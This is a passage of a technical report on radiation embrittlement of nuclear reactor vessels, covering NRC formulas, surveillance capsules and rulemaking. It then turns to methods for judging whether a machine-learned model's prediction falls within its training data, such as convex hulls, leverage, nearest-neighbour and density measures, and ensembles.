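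Rudland and colleagues attribute the underprediction to the shape of the fluence factor, which begins to flatten at about 3 × 10¹⁹. The developers lacked the data to fit the factor properly at higher fluences and probably did not expect anyone to use it there. Rudland (2022) called the flattening "non-physical" in *RPV Embrittlement*, a set of slides for state officials. The problem resembles the earlier example of curves A and B, except that here engineers later obtained some of the measurements needed to tell the curves apart.

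The staff report projects that 60 per cent of pressurized-water reactors, which keep their water liquid under high pressure, will pass a fluence of 3 × 10¹⁹ within 80 years of operation and that 25 per cent will pass 6 × 10¹⁹. The 25 per cent figure is uncertain because the staff apply it to all US reactors elsewhere in the report, and Rudland's slides from two weeks later give 34 per cent of pressurized-water reactors and 22 per cent of the whole fleet.

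To estimate the size of the error, the staff compared the 1988 formula with E900-15, the 2015 version of the E900 formula, for about 200 materials in 21 reactors. E900-15 has 32 fitted constants and uses the older formula's inputs plus temperature, manganese and phosphorus. At the inner surface of the vessel, its predictions were up to about 120 °F (67 °C) higher than the 1988 formula's. For the materials that limit each reactor's operation, the largest increases were about 60 °F for base metal and 40 °F for welds. For many welds at fluences below 4 × 10¹⁹, E900-15 gave lower predictions.

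These figures are differences between two formulas, and E900-15 is also fitted to data that become sparse above 3 to 4 × 10¹⁹. Rudland and colleagues judged it accurate up to 10²⁰ but expected it might also need updating as more high-fluence samples arrive.

### How much risk the error adds

Even if the predicted shift is wrong, a vessel fails only if its wall has a crack and the temperature or pressure changes suddenly enough. NRC staff therefore estimated how often a crack would go right through the wall, and compared the result with a limit of one in a million per year.

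For pressurized thermal shock, they projected the 21 reactors to 80 years and repeated the calculation with three embrittlement formulas. The results are upper estimates, at the 95th percentile. These were the three reactors with the highest values:

| Reactor | 1988 formula (per year) | E900-15 (per year) | EONY (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | below 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | below 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
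| B | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| H | 6.9 × 10⁻⁹ | below 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

All the values are below the limit of 10⁻⁶, but they depend heavily on the formula. For reactor B, the 1988 formula gives a risk more than 300 times as high as E900-15 does, so it does not always give the lower estimate. For reactor A, EONY gives a risk at least 600 times as high as either of the other formulas.

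For normal operation, which was harder to assess, the staff calculated the chance that a vessel would fail if it already had a particular crack and went through a particular cooldown. For a pressurized-water reactor cooling as fast as its limits allow, with a crack a quarter of the way through the vessel wall, that chance exceeded one in a million once the formula underpredicted the shift by 20 °F. For a shallow crack just through the vessel's steel lining, the threshold was 50 °F. At least a few plants will probably have larger errors than that after 80 years.

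The staff still expected the yearly risk to be well below one in a million, because such cracks are rare and operators seldom cool a vessel right along the limit. When they modelled 42 cooldowns and leak tests from real plants, the chance of failure was generally low.

This reassurance applies to the fleet in general. Plants differ in how their vessels were made and operated, and Rudland and colleagues warned that the true frequency could vary by several orders of magnitude between them. At plants with only a few low-fluence samples, the error could exceed 150 °F (83 °C) by 80 years, and the frequency could then exceed the limit. They found no evidence that any plant exceeds it, and were highly confident that the plants operating at the time were safe. But they were concerned that the safety margin shrinks as fluence rises, and that the shortage of samples makes it hard to tell by how much.

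### Surveillance capsules

Surveillance capsules can show how a plant's steel behaves before the vessel reaches the same fluence. Most sit closer to the core than the vessel wall, so their samples receive neutrons faster. The lead factor is the ratio of the capsule's rate to the wall's. With a lead factor of 3, a capsule removed after 20 years has received the fluence that the wall will reach after 60. Some capsules, particularly in boiling-water reactors, are placed where they receive neutrons more slowly than the wall.

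Capsules can also reveal when a plant does not follow the general trend. The staff report compares three plants. As fluence rose, the 1988 formula became more conservative at the first, increasingly underpredicted the shift at the second, and stayed conservative at the third. Nobody knows why they differ. If the owners of the first or third plant stopped testing and assumed that the pattern would continue, they might underestimate a later shift by up to 180 °F (100 °C).

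#### When new samples contradict the formula

Once a plant has two or more credible sets of capsule data, the guide lets its engineers adjust the formula by choosing the chemistry factor that best fits their samples. The fluence factor stays the same, so the adjustment raises or lowers the whole curve but cannot correct an error in its shape.

An invented example shows the consequence. Suppose the plate with a chemistry factor of 100 °F follows the formula exactly at first, but a late capsule shows a much larger shift:

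| Fluence (10¹⁹) | Measured shift (°F) | Original formula (°F) | After refitting (°F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 81 | 81 | 102 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 126 |
| 2 | 119 | 119 | 150 |
| 8 | 240 | 148 | 187 |

Refitting raises the chemistry factor to 126 °F. The curve is now too high for the three early samples and still 53 °F too low for the late one.

The guide's credibility test is meant to catch bad measurements, but it can also lead engineers to discard good evidence that the formula is wrong. For base metal, measurements should normally lie within 17 °F of the fitted curve, or 34 °F if they span a very wide range of fluence. The late sample falls outside both limits. If the engineers treat the data as not credible and go back to the original formula, the prediction is 92 °F too low. Rudland and colleagues describe the same danger using hypothetical high-fluence samples for a real plant, though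 they note that the NRC has sometimes approved other ways of judging credibility.

#### What deferral cost

Federal rules still base capsule schedules on a 1982 ASTM standard written for 40-year plants. The standard allows an owner to leave the last capsule in place until it has received up to twice the vessel's end-of-life fluence, and then to store it without testing. As licences grew longer, some owners moved "end of life" to 60 and then 80 years and postponed removing the last capsule each time. Since 1997, NRC staff have been able to check only whether a new schedule conforms to the standard, not whether it makes technical sense.

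According to Rudland, Turkey Point in Florida had delayed its fifth capsule four times by 2022, and Robinson, Surry and North Anna had each delayed capsules twice. At one unnamed plant in the staff report, the highest-fluence sample represents only about 25 years of operation, and all the tested capsules are from the range where the 1988 formula works well. The plant's projected fluence at 60 years is about where the formula begins to underpredict, and at 80 years it is well into the range where the formula is likely to fail.

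A delayed capsule collects the high fluence that the database lacks, but the owner goes without an intermediate result that could have shown whether the plant was departing from the formula while there were still years to adjust its operating limits. If the owner eventually stores the capsule untested, as the standard permits, the owner never gets the high-fluence result either.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has tried to supply some of the missing data. It put previously irradiated samples of 27 materials into two capsules and installed them in working reactors in 2016 and 2018. Ten more years of irradiation will add a fluence of about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, enough to test formulas up to 10²⁰. The flux is about 1.2 × 10¹¹, which is four times the flux at a typical vessel wall but much closer to it than the flux in a test reactor. The NRC expected the results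 after 2028. Retired vessels are another source of data. *Analysis of Attenuation Data from the Decommissioned Zion Unit 1 Reactor* (Sokolov and Stoller, 2025) reports tests on steel cut from one.

### NuScale's petition

Low temperature, like high fluence, can put a reactor outside the formula's data. The vessel in NuScale Power's small reactor would operate below 525 °F. For this case the NRC had accepted a correction that adds 1 °F to the shift for each 1 °F decrease in operating temperature. In August 2019, NuScale called the correction excessive and petitioned the NRC to let owners use E900-15 instead, with no correction within that formula's temperature range.

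The Commission denied NuScale's request in July 2025 in the NRC's *Alternative Method for Calculating Embrittlement for Steel Reactor Vessels* (2025), after NRC staff recommended denial in October 2021. The NRC found that NuScale had shown no immediate safety problem and provided no new information. It agreed that E900-15 predicts existing surveillance data more accurately than the 1988 formula, but the database behind E900-15 contains few samples at NuScale's operating temperature. E900-15 also lacks a procedure for checking predictions against a plant's own capsules.

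NuScale reasonably argued that E900-15 at least includes temperature, which the 1988 formula does not. However, including it does not help much where samples are scarce. The formula can be the best available for a hot vessel at high fluence but poorly supported for a cool one. The NRC also rejected NuScale's suggestion that E900-15 would suit advanced reactors generally, because most of those designs run much hotter than the vessels in the database.

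NuScale could have proposed an alternative to the 1 °F correction, and during the earlier review of its design it did propose another method but declined to support it. The guide's requirement for actual data therefore worked as intended here, because NuScale's design clearly crossed an explicit limit of 525 °F. An 80-year vessel crosses no such limit for fluence.

### The new rules and the direction on AI

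In March 2022, NRC staff asked for permission to change the rules. The Commission issued its direction more than three years later, on 15 July 2025. The NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2025) dates the three votes from April 2024 to July 2025. Two commissioners approved the plan and the third approved part of it. The notice denying NuScale's petition appeared eight days after the Commission's direction, but it still cited the staff's earlier judgement that updating the guide would bring little benefit because the risk was low.

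The Commission chose a targeted revision. According to *Reactor Pressure Vessel Embrittlement Rulemaking* (Poehler, 2026), staff are to add surveillance testing for long-term operation and revise the fluence function only for high-fluence vessels. The rule should ensure that capsule data cover the whole period a plant plans to run. Crowell had asked for this in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-22-0019*, arguing that plants should operate within well-understood conditions.

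The direction also tells staff not to limit owners unnecessarily to a single model. Marzano (2025), in *Commissioner Marzano Vote Comments on SECY-22-0019*, argued that this flexibility would avoid a new rulemaking each time data or designs change. That is an advantage, because the present formula has stayed in force for decades after better data became available. But the three formulas in the risk table disagree by factors of hundreds for some reactors, so an owner's choice of model could matter a great deal. A flexible rule would need to specify how owners show that their model is based on data that cover their vessel's conditions.

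The Commission told staff to explore whether AI could analyse existing embrittlement data as a supplement to future "coupon sampling" (testing steel samples). New samples would still matter because machine-learned models can fit the existing measurements closely but would be limited by the same shortage of high-fluence samples as the 1988 formula and E900-15.

In a white paper released on 2 June, *Potential Changes to Embrittlement And Surveillance Requirements For High-Fluence Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), NRC staff set out their preliminary technical views. Two weeks later, Poehler reported that the rulemaking had no schedule yet because the agency was coordinating it with other priorities. The NRC then called a public meeting for 17 November. The agenda in the NRC's *RPV Embrittlement and Surveillance for Long-Term Operation* (2026) included alternative embrittlement formulas, more flexible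 surveillance programs and direct measurement of fracture toughness, the steel's resistance to cracking, but did not list AI as a separate topic.

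## Measuring whether a new case lies within the data

The NRC's 1988 embrittlement formula has four inputs, so a short list of ranges can state where it applies. A machine-learned model may have nine inputs or several hundred, and its users need a calculation that shows whether a new case resembles the training data. Many of these calculations became standard in chemistry, where researchers use models to predict whether a substance is toxic. They call the region where a model's predictions are reliable its applicability domain.

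### Origins in toxicity prediction

Regulators have tens of thousands of chemicals to assess and cannot test them all. They fill some of the gaps with quantitative structure-activity relationship (QSAR) models, which predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's structure. These models assume that similar structures behave similarly, as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) explains in the *Guidance Document on the Validation of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2007). A prediction for a molecule unlike any in the training data therefore has little support.

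In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five principles for models used in regulation. The third is that a model should have "a defined domain of applicability". According to a note in the OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004), each model is reliable only for certain structures, physical properties and mechanisms of action. The note does not specify how to define the domain and recommends further work on it.

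The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) still prescribes no method, but it tells regulators to check each prediction as well as the model, because a valid model can give an unacceptable prediction. If a substance is clearly outside the domain, they should normally disregard the prediction. Near the boundary, they should look at other evidence of reliability, such as how well the model predicts similar substances. The framework also notes that developers can generally improve a model's performance by narrowing its domain, so an accuracy figure means little without the share of cases the domain excludes.

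Many developers skip this step. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models* found that 32 of the thyroid disruption models it covered, about 37 per cent, had no explicit domain.

According to a definition quoted in *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding*, a model should ideally predict "by interpolation not extrapolation". Chemists have many ways to calculate whether a model is interpolating, and the software library *Scikit-fingerprints* (2026) includes 11 of them. The methods below use only the inputs, so an engineer can apply them before anyone knows the outcome.

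### Range limits

The simplest method records the lowest and highest training value of each variable. A new case is inside the domain if, for every variable j,

minⱼ ≤ xⱼ ≤ maxⱼ

These limits form a box around the data. The method assumes that if every value is familiar, the combination is familiar too. The steel data of Jacobs and colleagues show how this can fail:

| Source | Flux (per cm² per second) | Fluence (per cm²) |
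|---|---|---|
| Power-plant surveillance samples | about 5 × 10⁸ to 5 × 10¹², nearly all below 10¹² | 10¹⁶ to 2 × 10²⁰ |
| IVAR test-reactor samples | 7 × 10¹⁰ to 10¹² | below 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| ATR2 test-reactor samples | 3.7 × 10¹² | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| A typical vessel after 80 years | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |

The 80-year vessel's flux and fluence are both well within the surveillance ranges, so it passes the test. But low flux and high fluence rarely occur together in the data. A few surveillance samples match the conditions of a 40-year vessel, and Jacobs and colleagues describe data for 80 to 100 years as sparse.

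This hole exists because a sample at the vessel's flux needs 80 years to reach the vessel's fluence, and no power reactor is that old. Surveillance capsules can reach that fluence sooner, but only at a higher flux. A range limit on exposure time would flag the 80-year vessel, even though separate limits on flux and fluence do not.

A few extreme samples can also stretch the box. Jacobs and colleagues fitted their model without six samples, with a fluence of about 10²¹, from another test-reactor program, ATR1. Including them would have raised the upper limit to five times the highest fluence in the surveillance data, with almost no samples in between.

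### The convex hull

The convex hull fits more tightly than a box. A new case x is inside it if x is a weighted average of the training cases:

x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1

A computer can search for suitable weights by linear programming, a standard optimisation method, without working out the hull's shape. If no such weights exist, the case is outside the hull. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) describes this test.

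The 80-year vessel lies outside the convex hull of the samples. Every sample has been exposed for less than 80 years, so its fluence is less than its flux multiplied by 80 years. The same is true of any weighted average of the samples, but not of the vessel. The hull test therefore works even if the data don't include time as a variable.

However, the test gives only a yes or no. A capsule with a lead factor of 3 reaches the wall's 80-year fluence in about 27 years. Even if the data contained thousands of such samples, the vessel would still be outside the hull, and the test would not show how close it was to the data, which an engineer would want to know.

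The method also assumes that the training cases leave no large gaps inside the hull. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training cases arranged in a ring. The empty middle counts as inside the hull, although no training case is near it.

#### Hulls with many variables

With many variables, almost every new case falls outside the hull, including perfectly ordinary ones. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, cite a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, a new point is almost certain to be outside the hull unless the number of training points exceeds roughly

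2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, this is about 11 trillion points. With more variables, a case can be unusual in many more directions, and being the most extreme in just one of them puts it outside.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. They reduced each image to a few random weighted sums of its pixels and counted the test images inside the hull of the training images:

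| Image collection | Training images | Inside with 10 variables | With 20 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 50,000 | 83% | 12% | 0% |
| CIFAR (small photographs) | 50,000 | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs) | 1 million | 81% | 48% | 22% |

Image classifiers do well on test images outside the convex hull of their training data, so Balestriero and colleagues conclude that being outside the hull does not indicate poor accuracy. For a model with hundreds of variables, a hull test would flag nearly every case, which makes the warning uninformative. If there are more variables than training cases, the hull is flat in some directions and a new case will almost never be in it.

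This does not make extrapolation safe. The test images came from the same sources as the training images, so they were outside the hull without being unusual. *Over-parameterization* (2022) also found test images outside the hull with 64 variables, but described the extrapolation as limited. How far a case lies outside the hull is therefore more useful to know than whether it is outside. A hull test may still be informative for the steel model, which has nine inputs, though its 2,048 surveillance samples fill the space much more thinly than 50,000 images.

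### Leverage

Leverage comes from linear regression and measures how far a case is from the centre of the training data:

h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

X is a table with one row per training case, one column per variable and a column of ones for the intercept. The vector x holds the new case's values in the same order. In a linear model, the leverage h times the variance of the measurement noise equals the part of the prediction's variance that comes from uncertain coefficients. When the leverage is high, small errors in the estimated coefficients therefore have a large effect on the prediction.

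A common cutoff for leverage is 3(p + 1)/n, where p is the number of variables and n is the number of training cases. This is three times the average leverage of those cases. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of long-lasting industrial chemicals, combines this cutoff with range limits.

With one variable, the calculation is short enough to do by hand. Suppose there are 20 training cases and the modeller has standardised the variable, which means rescaling it to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a case z standard deviations from the mean, the formula becomes

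h = (1 + z²) / 20

The cutoff is 3 × 2/20 = 0.3.

| Standard deviations from the mean | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | inside |
| 1 | 0.10 | inside |
| 2 | 0.25 | inside |
| 3 | 0.50 | outside |

The boundary is 2.24 standard deviations from the mean, and collecting more data does not move it, because n appears in both the leverage and the cutoff. With 20,000 training cases in a bell-shaped distribution, about 500 would be beyond the boundary, so the method would give warnings in a region with hundreds of examples.

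Leverage can also mislead when the data don't form a single cloud around their centre. Suppose ten cases are at −1 and ten at +1. The mean is 0, so a new case at 0 has a leverage of 0.05, the lowest possible, although there are no data there. If the true relation is a straight line, a fitted line will still predict well at 0, but a neural network could predict almost anything in the gap.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

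A more direct method is to measure the distance from the new case to the training cases closest to it. The average distance to the k nearest is

dₖ(x) = (1/k) × (‖x − x₁‖ + … + ‖x − xₖ‖)

where x₁ to xₖ are the k nearest training cases. In the example with two clusters, a new case at 0 is one standard deviation from every training case, while a new case at +1 has ten neighbours at distance zero. The gap that leverage misses is now easy to see.

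Measuring distance to the k nearest neighbours assumes that nearby entries are separate pieces of evidence. With k = 1, one mistyped record can make a strange case look familiar. A larger k helps, but five samples from the same capsule could still count as five neighbours even though they share one irradiation history.

A single distance cutoff may also suit only part of the data. A distance that is normal among the few high-fluence samples would be suspicious among the many low-fluence ones. Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, therefore give each training case its own threshold, based on how the data are distributed.

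Some distance measures discard important information. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two cases from the origin, so it treats the points (1, 1) and (10, 10) as identical. Another measure averages the arrows from the new case to its neighbours and takes the length of the result. If the new case is at the centre of a ring of evenly spaced neighbours, the arrows cancel out and the score is zero, however far away the neighbours are.

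### Mahalanobis distance

Mahalanobis distance takes account of how the variables move together:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of the training data and S is their covariance matrix, which records each variable's spread and its relation to the others. For two standardised variables u and v with correlation r, this becomes

D² = (u² − 2ruv + v²) / (1 − r²)

Suppose the correlation between flux and fluence is 0.8, a figure invented for this example. Two cases at the same ordinary distance from the mean then get very different scores:

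| Case | u (flux) | v (fluence) | Ordinary distance | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High flux, high fluence | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.05 |
| Low flux, high fluence | −1 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The second case goes against the usual pattern, and its distance is three times as large. Mahalanobis distance can therefore detect the gap in the steel data when the correlation is strong.

The method has the same weakness as leverage, since both assume that the data form one oval cloud. With an intercept in the model and a covariance matrix calculated by dividing by n, leverage is (1 + D²)/n, so the two measures rank cases identically. Both would give the best possible score to a case in the empty middle of a ring of data. Steel data could cause a similar problem, because test reactors and power plants produce separate clusters that no single oval describes well.

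### Kernel density

Kernel density estimation makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. It places a small hump on every training case and adds the humps together:

f(x) = (1 / (n bᵖ)) × [K((x − x₁)/b) + … + K((x − xₙ)/b)]

K determines the shape of each hump, and the bandwidth b determines its width. The density is high where many humps overlap and low in gaps, even when the gap is in the middle of the data. A case near many training cases has a higher density than one near a single outlier.

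The method depends on the humps being wide enough to join neighbouring cases but narrow enough to leave real gaps visible. Such a width is difficult to find with many variables. A window that covers a fifth of each variable's range takes in 4 per cent of the space with two variables, but only about 0.00005 per cent with nine. If the 2,048 surveillance samples were spread evenly, nearly every such window would be empty. Real samples cluster, which helps, but a new case can still have zero density because the data are thin everywhere.

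### Learning the cutoff from errors

The distance and density methods all need a cutoff, and nearness to the data matters only if it is related to accuracy. Schultz and colleagues address both problems by basing the cutoff on how well the model predicts held-out cases.

They first standardise the inputs and estimate the density of the training data. Their hump, called an Epanechnikov kernel, falls to exactly zero one bandwidth from its centre. They then convert the density into a dissimilarity score:

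d = 1 − f(x) / (highest density at any training case)

A score of 0 means the case is in the densest part of the data, and a score of 1 means no training case is within one bandwidth of it. In an invented example, the five training cases are at −0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 and 3, and the bandwidth is 1. Each hump has height 1 − distance², ignoring a constant that cancels.

| New case at | Total height of the humps | d |
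|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |

The case at 3 matches the lone outlier, so it scores better than the case at 1.2. The cases at 2 and 10 both score 1, so the score does not show how far outside the data a case lies.

#### Four definitions of "outside"

To learn the cutoff, Schultz and colleagues need examples that are known to be inside or outside the domain. No definition is universally accepted, so they try four:

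| Basis | What counts as outside |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | A material that experts consider unrelated to the training data |
| Single error | A case whose error is at least the average distance of the training outcomes from their mean |
| Group error | A group of cases with similar d whose root-mean-square error is at least the standard deviation of the training outcomes |
| Error bars | A group whose error bars match its actual errors no better than one fixed error bar would |

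For the last three, they repeatedly withhold data, train the model on the rest, and record the errors and scores for the withheld cases. Some withheld sets are random, and others are whole clusters of similar cases.

The cutoff is the value of d that best reproduces the inside and outside labels. Precision is the share of accepted cases that are truly inside, and recall is the share of inside cases that the cutoff accepts. The method chooses the cutoff with the highest F1 score:

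F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A user who wants stricter warnings can instead choose the cutoff by requiring a minimum precision. Once the cutoff is fixed, checking a new case takes only its inputs.

#### Single errors and groups

Schultz and colleagues tested the method on four materials data sets and one synthetic set, with four types of model. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all cutoffs. A perfect score is 1, and the baseline, in brackets below, is the share of cases or groups that are inside. These are the results for the strength of steel alloys:

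| Model | Single errors | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regressions | 0.69 (0.45) | 0.96 (0.36) |
| Neural networks | 0.68 (0.49) | 1.00 (0.47) |
| Support vector regressions | 0.62 (0.49) | 1.00 (0.20) |
| Random forest | 0.83 (0.64) | 1.00 (0.47) |

The method is weak at finding single large errors but very good at finding groups with large errors, partly because luck affects individual errors. A prediction far from the data can happen to be right, and one close to the data can be wrong because of a noisy measurement. Averaging over a group removes most of this luck.

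The group test is also much easier. Schultz and colleagues sort the withheld cases by d and divide them into ten groups of about equal size. A perfect score requires only that the groups above some cutoff in d have large average errors and the groups below it do not. Schultz and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the cutoff on the same groups can lead to overfitting. Forming the groups by d could also favour the method slightly, so they include the test on single errors.

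The results therefore support a statement such as "cases this dissimilar are poorly predicted on average". They are much weaker evidence about whether a particular prediction is wrong, which is what the owner of a reactor vessel would want to know.

#### Results for reactor steel

One of the data sets contains 2,049 measurements of embrittlement in vessel steel. For single errors, the area is between 0.86 and 0.92, against baselines of 0.63 to 0.74. For groups, it is at least 0.99 for every model.

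The learned cutoffs performed less well. With the random forest, 74 per cent of the withheld steel cases were inside. The chosen cutoff accepted practically every case, so precision was also 74 per cent and recall was 100 per cent. The F1 score was still 0.85, because F1 is high when most cases are inside and the cutoff accepts everything. The same thing happened in 7 of the 20 combinations of data and model in the single-error test. The neural networks did better on reactor steel, with a precision of 88 per cent and a recall of 91 per cent.

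The chosen cutoff was 0.99 or 1.00 in all 20 combinations. A cutoff that high accepts almost any case within one bandwidth of a training case. In the invented example, it would accept the case at 3 because of a single outlier, which removes much of the advantage of using density. A lower cutoff would restore that advantage but would also reject more good predictions.

The method perfectly separated vessel steel from 15 unrelated alloys, including brass and aluminium alloys, but this was an easy test. The unrelated alloys had no recorded flux or fluence, so Schultz and colleagues filled in the averages from the vessel data. The test therefore shows that the score can detect an unfamiliar composition, but not whether it can detect an unfamiliar combination of flux and fluence.

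The standard for being inside the data is also lenient, since the model only has to do better than guessing the average. If the training shifts had a standard deviation of 40 °C, a group with a typical error of 39 °C would pass. *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) applies the same method with a limit of about half the standard deviation. A stricter limit is more useful, but it can be too strict for the score to reliably identify which cases meet it. On the synthetic data, precision fell to 19 per cent when Schultz and colleagues reduced the error permitted on a single prediction to a hundredth of the typical spread.

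Results were mixed when cases were classed as "outside" because their error bars were unreliable. The method separated the groups perfectly in 9 of the 20 combinations, but F1 was 0.7 or lower in another 9. A score that identifies large errors may therefore be poor at identifying unreliable error bars.

### Comparing the methods

*Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models* (Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage, 2024) compared eight techniques, some with several variants, on five public data sets about housing, buildings, wine and shellfish. The drug company GSK sponsored the work to learn when to trust predictions of vaccine yield.

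For each technique, they ranked the test cases from most to least familiar. They then measured how many cases a user could accept, starting with the most familiar, before the average error exceeded a set limit. A higher share is better:

| Measure | Average share accepted |
|---|---|
| Disagreement among copies of the model | 62% |
| Leverage | 48% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 46% |
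| Average distance to five neighbours | 46% |
| Cosine similarity | 23% |
| Length of the averaged arrows | 10% |

The best measure uses the model's own predictions as well as the inputs. Leverage and neighbour distance perform almost equally on average, but their results vary widely between data sets. Leverage accepted 68 per cent of cases for Californian housing but only 27 per cent for wine, where both neighbour distances did better.

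This benchmark is seriously limited for judging extrapolation because Khurshid and colleagues split each data set at random, so the test cases came from the same conditions as the training cases. The ranking shows which measures best find the less accurate predictions within familiar conditions, and it could change if the test cases came from new conditions.

Methods also disagree about individual cases. In *A Quantitative Structure-Activity Relationship for Human Plasma Protein Binding*, 3 of 42 test chemicals were outside the data when judged by range limits, 2 when judged by distance to five neighbours, and 1 when judged by distance to 25. *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models* found that the convex hull and density methods excluded the most test chemicals, which limited the models' use.

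In a larger comparison, *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 detectors, and the best averaged only 0.531 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. However, they applied the detectors to a neural network's internal representation of a material instead of to the inputs. They suggest running the detectors directly on composition and structure as a next step.

### Choosing and scaling the variables

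The choice of variables can matter more than the choice of method. Without scaling, the distance between two steel samples depends almost entirely on fluence, because fluences differ by 10¹⁹ and copper contents by tenths of a per cent. Standardising the variables solves that problem but gives them all equal weight, including those that hardly affect embrittlement.

Taking logarithms can reverse the answer. Suppose there are 20 steel samples, four at each of the fluences 0.1, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 × 10¹⁹, and the new vessel has a fluence of 8 × 10¹⁹. With one variable and 20 cases, the leverage cutoff is again 0.3:

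| Variable | Vessel's distance from the mean | Leverage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluence | 4.7 standard deviations | 1.13 | outside |
| Logarithm of fluence | 1.8 standard deviations | 0.21 | inside |

The vessel has twice the highest fluence in the data, but it still counts as within the data on the logarithmic scale. At constant flux, a logarithm makes the step from 40 to 80 years the same size as the step from one year to two. Schultz and colleagues used logarithms of flux and fluence for reactor steel, which is reasonable when the values span several orders of magnitude, but this shrinks the difference that matters for long operation. A simple range limit would flag this vessel on either scale.

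Irrelevant variables can hide an unusual value. With p standardised variables, a case that is average on every variable has a root-mean-square distance of √p from the training cases. Moving it four standard deviations away in one variable raises the distance to √(p + 16). That is an increase from 1.7 to 4.4 with three variables, but only from 10 to 10.8 with 100, which is easy to miss. The Pistoia Alliance's *How should the applicability domain of the model be expressed?*, a guidance note from a life-science industry group, warns that chemists often describe molecules with hundreds or thousands of features, of which only a few help with prediction.

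Selecting the relevant variables first helps. In one of their materials data sets, Schultz and colleagues increased the number of variables from 25 to as many as 1,000. F1 was about 0.09 lower with the larger sets of variables than with 25 or 50. They recommend reducing the number to 50 or fewer.

Prediction errors can guide the choice of which variables to limit. In *Outlier-Based Domain of Applicability Identification for Materials Property Prediction Models*, Panapitiya and Saldanha (2023) trained a model to predict how well molecules dissolve in water, repeating the training 1,000 times on different random splits of the data. They identified the 20 per cent of molecules with the largest or most variable errors, then looked for variables in which these molecules had more extreme values than the others. This produced 21 limits, such as a maximum number of rings. Applying all of them excluded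 10.6 per cent of the test molecules and reduced the root-mean-square error from 1.04 to 0.90. Limits on randomly chosen variables worked less well.

This approach can find only those variables that caused errors in the existing data. Exposure time is the important variable for the 80-year vessel, but a modeller could test many random splits of the steel data without discovering this, because none of the withheld samples would be 80 years old. An engineer who knows that slow irradiation may cause different damage can add time to the list. If flux does not matter for that steel, the resulting warning will be a false alarm, because the test-reactor samples already cover the vessel's fluence.

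## Warning signals from the model itself

In the comparison by Khurshid and colleagues, disagreement among copies of a model was a better indicator of its less accurate predictions than any measure of distance between inputs. Many models also give an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, and users can inspect the values a neural network computes internally. These signals take little computation to obtain once the model is trained. Whether they change when a case falls outside the conditions in the data depends on the type of model.

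### Uncertainty outside the data

#### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process predicts a value from the training cases around it, and its uncertainty depends on how close they are. The modeller starts with a prior, which gives the mean and standard deviation expected before seeing any data. A function called the kernel then sets how quickly the influence of a training case fades with distance. For a single noise-free training case with outcome y₁ at distance d, a common kernel gives:

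prediction = m + ρ(y₁ − m)

standard deviation = s√(1 − ρ²), where ρ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²)

Here m and s are the prior mean and standard deviation, and ℓ is the distance over which influence fades. Suppose the only training case is the last point from the earlier steel example, a shift of 48 °C at a fluence of 4 × 10¹⁹. With an invented prior of 30 ± 20 °C and ℓ = 1, the results are:

| Fluence (10¹⁹) | Prediction (°C) | Standard deviation (°C) |
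|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48 | 0 |
| 5 | 41 | 16 |
| 6 | 32 | 20 |
| 8 | 30 | 20 |

The model's uncertainty grows quickly outside the data, which makes it a useful warning. But it stops growing at the prior value, and the prediction drifts back to the prior mean. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) gives this as the general limit for common kernels. At a fluence of 8, a 95 per cent range would run from about −10 to 70 °C, which misses both curve A (96 °C) and curve B (138 °C). The engineer should treat an uncertainty close to the prior value as a sign that the model has no relevant data, and should not use the range itself.

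Adding a linear term to the kernel lets the prediction continue a trend, with uncertainty that keeps growing. This works better if the true relation stays straight, but it would not predict the bend in curve B.

#### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting points or on different random samples of the data. The spread of their predictions is used as an estimate of uncertainty. Curves A and B differ by 42 °C at a fluence of 8, so an ensemble containing both would give a clear warning there, but an ensemble of five models that all resemble curve A would give no warning.

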